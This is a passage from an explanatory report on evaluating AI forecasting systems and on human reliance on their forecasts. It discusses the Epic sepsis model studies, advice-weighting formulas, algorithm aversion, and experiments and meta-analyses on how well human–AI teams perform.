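Much of the gap between the two figures probably came from timing. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83. By then, doctors who suspect sepsis have often started to order tests and drugs, and those orders can affect the model's score. Both figures could therefore be accurate, but only the lower one measured how well the model predicted sepsis before it began, which is what a hospital would want from an early warning. Buyers could not tell from Epic's range whether it included scores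 from after sepsis began.

A later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), supports this explanation. It examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.62 when the researchers used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, when they also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to respond.

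The model could still be useful as a reminder. In a randomised trial of 598 patients in another American hospital's emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed the model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists for some of the patients. The typical patient in that group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Part of the benefit may have come from involving a pharmacist. A hospital deciding whether to keep the model would want both kinds of study, since a trial in one emergency department doesn't show how many cases the model misses elsewhere.

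Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022. The company changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. These changes address the main criticisms, but they also make outside evidence harder to apply. The Michigan results are for the old version, and a good result at one hospital is weak evidence about a model trained on another hospital's patients.

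### Disclosure that users don't read

Most people who buy a forecast will never read a technical report or a model card. Wang and Qin (2026) propose simpler labels for AI weather forecasts in *From speed to trust*. A label could also help users of other forecasts if it gave the date, the version tested and the company's financial interest, but they would still have to take the accuracy figure on trust.

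Even professionals don't decide whether to trust an AI tool from documents alone. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 US government weather forecasters about new AI tools that predict hail or types of storm. The researchers showed them how each tool worked, who had developed it and how well it had performed. The forecasters didn't automatically trust the tools after this introduction; their trust developed over time. They can compare a tool's predictions with the next day's weather, which someone with a forecast about 2040 can't do.

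Disclosure helps users who cannot verify a forecast themselves mainly when other people examine what was disclosed. Danny Halawi could test FiveThirtyNine on new questions because its developers had published their code, and people who had never opened the code could learn from his result. If nobody competent examines what a company discloses, or nobody publishes what they find, users gain very little, though the company may be somewhat more careful because it knows that someone could check.

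### What an outside evaluator needs

Wong and colleagues didn't need Epic's code. They had the scores that the model had given real patients, the time of each score, and medical records that showed who developed sepsis. An evaluator of a forecasting service could similarly learn a lot without seeing inside the system, given:

- the version that customers use, at the same level of effort, with notice of any change during the test
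- freedom to ask new questions, from an account that the company can't recognise as the tester's
- a complete, dated record of past forecasts, including abandoned versions
- enough detail about any backtests to check them for leakage
- a way to add or remove documents and market prices, to see what the forecasts depend on
- the company's positions on the questions at the time it made its forecasts.

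Only the last four need the company's cooperation. Anyone can buy forecasts and wait for the questions to resolve, and the cost is modest. FutureSearch compared its system with the best single model on 1,810 questions and measured the difference in their scores to within about 0.003. Based on that result, an evaluator would need about 330 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 between two similar systems. At the $8 per question that Alexander paid, the forecasts would cost about $2,600 for each system.

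The evaluator must also be free to publish a bad result. A company that pays for a test and can veto the report will tend to release only the favourable ones. Buyers should ask who paid, who chose the questions, and whether the contract allowed the evaluator to publish without the company's approval. The Michigan researchers were well placed to publish a bad result because they worked for one of Epic's customers, not for Epic.

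## How people rely on automated forecasts

Even a system that has passed every outside test helps a user only if she gives its forecasts the right weight. Asking how much she trusts the system won't reveal how much weight she gives them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. A user may distrust a forecast and still follow it because she has no time to look for anything better.

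### Measuring reliance

In a typical experiment, a person makes a forecast, sees the advice and then revises. Researchers can then calculate her weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast).

Suppose a donor thinks there is a 25% chance that US colds will halve by 2040, then reads FutureSearch's forecast of 7% and revises her estimate to 16%. She has moved 9 of the 18 percentage points between her original estimate and the forecast, so her weight on advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the forecast and 1 if she had adopted it. Measured in log-odds, the same revision has a weight of only 0.38, because going from 16% to 7% changes the odds by a larger factor than going from 25% to 16%.

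People usually give advice too little weight. Önkal, Gönül and De Baets (2019), in *Trusting Forecasts*, cite a 1997 finding by Harvey and Fischer that people take in only 20–30% of advice on average. If a user's typical error is u, the system's is a, and the two errors are unrelated, the best weight on the system is

u² / (u² + a²).

If the user and the system forecast equally well and their errors are independent, the most accurate way to combine their forecasts is to give the system's a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0.25 is right only if the system's typical error is about 1.7 times the user's.

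People can agree with a forecast without relying on it. A donor who believed 7% both before and after reading a 7% forecast agrees with it, but the system may not have influenced her at all. (Her weight on advice is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.) A donor who moved from 40% to 7% did rely on the system, but may have been wise to do so. In their review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) therefore looked for studies that also checked whether the advice was correct. They found 22, of which 20 used a multi-step design. In these studies, people over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice.

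That definition works for a chatbot that names the wrong capital city, but not for probabilities. Suppose a well-calibrated system gives an 80% chance to each of 100 events, and a user bets on all of them. About 20 won't happen, and a researcher who graded the advice by outcomes would count 20 cases of over-reliance, even though the forecasts were good and the user couldn't have known which events those would be. Conversely, if a system says 95% when the evidence supports only 60%, and the event happens, a user who copied the forecast will seem to have relied on it correctly.

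Researchers can better judge reliance over many questions. They can calculate how much weight on the system's forecasts would have given a user the best average Brier score. The user over-relied if she gave the forecasts more weight than that, and under-relied if she gave them less. This requires many resolved questions, or a simulated world that researchers can replay to find the true probability of each outcome.

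### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, a tendency they called algorithm aversion. In their experiments, participants could earn money for accurate forecasts of outcomes such as how well business students had done. They chose whether their earnings would depend on the forecasts of a statistical model or those of a person, often themselves. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

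In a study published in 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore gave people identical advice on estimates and forecasts, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, those who thought it came from an algorithm gave it more weight, an effect the researchers called "algorithm appreciation". Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

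Both findings can be true, partly because the people in the 2019 experiments hadn't watched the algorithm fail. People also did different tasks in the two sets of experiments. Suppose someone gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.4 and another person's a weight of 0.3. She appreciates algorithms by the 2019 measure, but she still gives most of the weight to her own opinion, so she might well choose her own forecast over the algorithm's if she had to pick one.

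Experienced forecasters may say that they trust algorithms about as much as they trust experts. Önkal and colleagues surveyed 134 people in Turkey who made and used forecasts at work. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated their trust in statistical forecasts at 3.51 and in experts' forecasts at 3.54. Yet companies' forecasters routinely adjust statistical forecasts, often for no good reason, and make them less accurate. In one experiment that Önkal and colleagues cite, people could press a button to see which forecasting method the software recommended. They pressed it for 14.1% of the forecasts and ended up with the recommended method for 9.2%.

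Distrust is only one possible reason for such adjustments. Önkal and colleagues suggest that people may also adjust forecasts because they see patterns in random variation, worry about losing their skills, or want to feel in control. Some adjust a forecast for political reasons or confuse it with a target.

Algorithm aversion could be a particular problem for probability forecasts, because even an excellent system will often seem to be wrong. A user who counts every unlikely event that happens as a mistake will soon abandon a good system. But a system that forecasts only events in 2040 will not visibly fail for years. Its users may go on trusting it, as people do with algorithms they have never seen err, which would make them most forgiving of forecasts that nobody can check.

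### Forecasting with a chatbot

Most of these experiments gave people a number from a statistical model. A language model can also discuss the question, which might make people rely on it differently. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this with 991 people recruited online in November 2023. The participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the number of migrants crossing the Mediterranean, the dollar–ruble exchange rate, and the total computing power of the Bitcoin network.

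One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, which was instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, but it was instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts. The researchers measured errors on a scale that made them comparable across the six questions.

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
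|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, good instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, poor instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The good assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the deliberately poor one by 28%, which was not a significant difference. This is odd, because when the researchers asked the two assistants for forecasts directly, the poor one was further off on all six questions. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one.

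The Bitcoin question accounts for much of this result. Many people seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin and given answers that were far too low. The poor assistant's users gave much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced the error by 41% and the poor one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data, so these figures are less reliable than the ones that include it.

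Surprisingly, even a bad adviser helped. Schoenegger and colleagues think that discussing numbers and uncertainty may have made people think harder. It may also have helped because many people had no idea how large the quantities were, so even a poor estimate brought them closer to the right answer. If this second explanation is right, a bad adviser would help less with probabilities, since no forecast can be wrong by more than 50 percentage points when the real chance is 50%.

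The poor assistant may also have harmed the group's combined forecast. Without the Bitcoin question, the error of the median forecast was 0.28 for the poor assistant's users, 0.15 for the control group and 0.11 for the good assistant's users. The poor assistant's users may have had the highest error because they shared its mistakes, which taking a median can't remove. But when all six questions were included, they had the most accurate median forecast.

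The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show that people with GPT-4 Turbo did better than they would have with no AI. It also doesn't show whether they did better than GPT-4 Turbo would have on its own.

### When human judgement makes the forecast worse

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well people, AI models and combinations of the two predicted which of 30 US technology projects, all still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, would raise the most. About twenty AI models compared every pair of projects, and 346 people with management experience each compared three pairs. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or the internet.

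The researchers then compared each ranking with the money the projects raised. A perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1, and random rankings would average 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.74. The investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, which was better than the investor alone but worse than Gemini alone. Csaszar and colleagues call this an augmentation trap, in which a company adds human judgement to improve a good forecast but makes it worse.

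The researchers combined the investors' rankings with the AI's by formula. No investor revised a ranking after seeing the AI's, so the result is about averaging, not how people respond to advice. The investors also had no chance to contribute anything the AI didn't know, because they and the AI worked from the same anonymous 500-word summaries, which another AI model had written. An investor who had met the founders might have improved the combined ranking.

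The advice to use only the best model is also hard to follow, because the researchers identified Gemini as the best only after the projects closed. Claude models were among the strongest on many standard tests but ranked near the bottom here. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 other projects, the models' accuracy rankings correlated at about 0.54 with those from the first test. A model's record on similar questions would therefore have helped a user choose, but not reliably.

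The managers did much better on a measure that may matter more to an investor. Their top five choices raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices. This is weak evidence that the managers were good at picking successful projects, because one project accounted for about 40% of the money raised by the top five.

Experiments in which people do see the AI's advice support the same conclusion. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks that ranged well beyond forecasting. It reports differences in performance in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

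| Performance of person and AI together | Difference |
|---|---|
| Compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Compared with the person, where the person was better | +0.46 |
| Compared with the AI, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

AI helped people on average, but where the AI was better than the people, it would have done better alone than the two did together. A company could truthfully advertise the first result without mentioning the second.

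One set of experiments in the review used the same design for several tasks. When recognising fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI only when they are good at the task themselves.

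Simple averaging can also explain why human–AI teams often finish between the two. Suppose a user's forecasts are typically wrong by 20 percentage points and the system's by 10, with no general tendency to be too high or too low. Her final forecast will typically be wrong by this many points:

| Weight on the system | Unrelated errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (user alone) | 20 | 20 |
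| 0.25 | 15.2 | 16.4 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 1 (system alone) | 10 | 10 |

A user who gives the system's forecasts the usual weight of about 0.25 improves on her own forecasts but still does much worse than the system alone. To beat the system, she would have to give its forecasts a weight of more than 0.6, and her errors would have to differ enough from the system's.

### What changes reliance

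Developers and researchers have tried many ways to help people rely on AI when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong, with mixed results. Among the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that an intervention improved reliance, five that it worsened reliance, and six that it had no clear effect.

Letting people see the outcomes seems a promising way to improve how they work with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' review and found that only ten included a condition in which people learned the right answers during the task. In those conditions, people working with the AI outperformed the better of the human alone and the AI alone by 0.12 standard deviations, compared with a shortfall of 0.17 where people didn't learn the answers.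 The difference is statistically uncertain, and no experiment compared people who saw the answers with similar people who didn't, so something else about the studies may explain it.

Explanations of the AI's answers were associated with better results only in studies that also showed people the outcomes. When people got explanations but didn't see outcomes, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. This is discouraging for long-range forecasting, where users usually get an explanation but no outcome.

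Seeing outcomes doesn't always improve how people use forecasts. Önkal and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment in which people kept changing forecasts after learning that their changes were making the forecasts less accurate. Berger and colleagues caution that feedback is less useful when it is late or noisy, and feedback on probability forecasts is often both.

A visible track record lets users draw on other people's experience with a system. It may increase trust, since research on automation has found that publicising a system's past successes makes it more credible. But a list of individual forecasts also shows every miss, and in the 2015 experiments people rejected a model even after seeing it outperform a human forecaster. A seller could instead show the system's average score beside that of people like the user on the same questions. This would focus users on whether the system is likely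 to forecast better than they would, although nobody seems to have shown that it leads them to give forecasts the right weight.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that stating how confident the AI is in each answer made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. A probability forecast already states confidence, so a seller who adds "high confidence" to a forecast of 7% may only confuse people. Some will think the event is likely, and others that the real chance can't be far from 7%. A range would be clearer, and its wording matters. Önkal and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted a range more when its ends were labelled "best case" and "worst case" than when they were labelled as upper and lower bounds. The numbers meant the same either way, so the extra trust had nothing to do with accuracy.

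Checking the AI's answers helps only people who decide to do it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot showed each person three right answers and three wrong ones. People could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded whether they did.

People still relied too much on chatbots even though checking the answers was easy. Some checked everything, while others never saw a need to. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes they already had, such as their trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer itself. People were also more likely to accept wrong answers from a friendly chatbot than from a neutral one. Those who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not.

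Yazan and colleagues paid participants 10 pence for each question they answered, which gave them little financial reason to check. A donor with a large grant at stake would presumably try harder. But participants could look up the answers, and nobody can yet look up the outcome of a forecast about 2040. The study let people check but didn't urge them to, so it doesn't show whether a reminder would have helped. Since people tended to check either every time or never, a reminder would be most useful if it reached those who never check.

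Making people decide before they see an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with two other ways to slow people down, on a task in which people chose healthier ingredients for meals. As a group, the three methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which gives companies little reason to adopt them.

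Anyone can use this method without the company's help by writing down a forecast before opening the system's. If a donor values her time at $50 an hour, spending ten minutes on this costs her about $8, as much as the forecast itself. She can then see how far the system has changed her estimate, and she can look for a mistake where the two forecasts differ widely. The risk is that she becomes attached to her own number and gives the system too little weight. Most experiments on advice ask people for a forecast first, so they may underestimate how much people rely on a system when they have no forecast of their own to defend.

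### When the system is the better forecaster

The best AI systems now forecast short-range questions about as well as strong human forecasters, and most users are not strong forecasters. A user who adopts such a system's forecasts unchanged relies on it heavily, but her forecasts will probably be more accurate on average than if she had adjusted them.

The table above shows when her own forecast is still worth including. If her typical error is twice the system's and their errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for her forecast is 0.2, which cuts the typical error from the system's 10 points to 8.9. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight is zero. In general, her forecast adds nothing if the correlation is at least as high as the ratio of the system's typical error to hers. A correlation that high is more likely if she read the same articles as the system or asked another chatbot for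 help.

Schoenegger and colleagues compare human help with AI forecasts to human help in chess. By their account, people were much better than computers until 1994, could still improve a computer's play for about ten years after that, and then had little to add. They expect that human help with forecasts could become unnecessary in the same way. The comparison is weaker for long-range questions, because winning games showed that chess programs played well, but no AI system has a record on forecasts 14 years ahead. Users therefore still have to judge whether the system is good at forecasting their kind of question.

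A donor may also have information that the system lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. A donor might have heard privately that the lead scientist on the nasal-spray project is about to resign. If she thinks this halves the odds of success, she should lower a forecast of 7% to about 3.6%. She could also add the rumour to her question and run the system again, though it might give the rumour too much weight.

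People too often think they know something that justifies changing a forecast. In the food-sales experiment described earlier, people who saw only the forecast changed 86% of the forecasts they reviewed, although they knew nothing that the model didn't. One safeguard is to adjust a forecast only for a specific fact that the system's reasons don't mention. Another is to save the original and adjusted versions of each forecast and compare their Brier scores later. Detecting a small improvement can take hundreds of resolved questions, so this comparison is practical for a company with many short-range forecasts but not for a donor with a handful of long-range ones.

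Even with a perfect forecast, the user has to decide how much success is worth to her, what else she could do with her money, and how much risk she can bear. For example, a 7% chance of halving colds may justify a grant if success would be worth a hundred times the cost, but not if it would be worth only five times. Csaszar and colleagues similarly expect people to contribute most before and after the forecast, by choosing the question, gathering information, and acting on the answer.

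Heavy reliance can also do harm that isn't visible in any single forecast. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who leave their thinking to AI may lose both the skill and the motivation to solve problems themselves. A user who has stopped making forecasts may not notice if the company switches to a worse model. Writing down her own forecast first for one question in ten would keep her in practice with little effort, and she could still act on the system's number.
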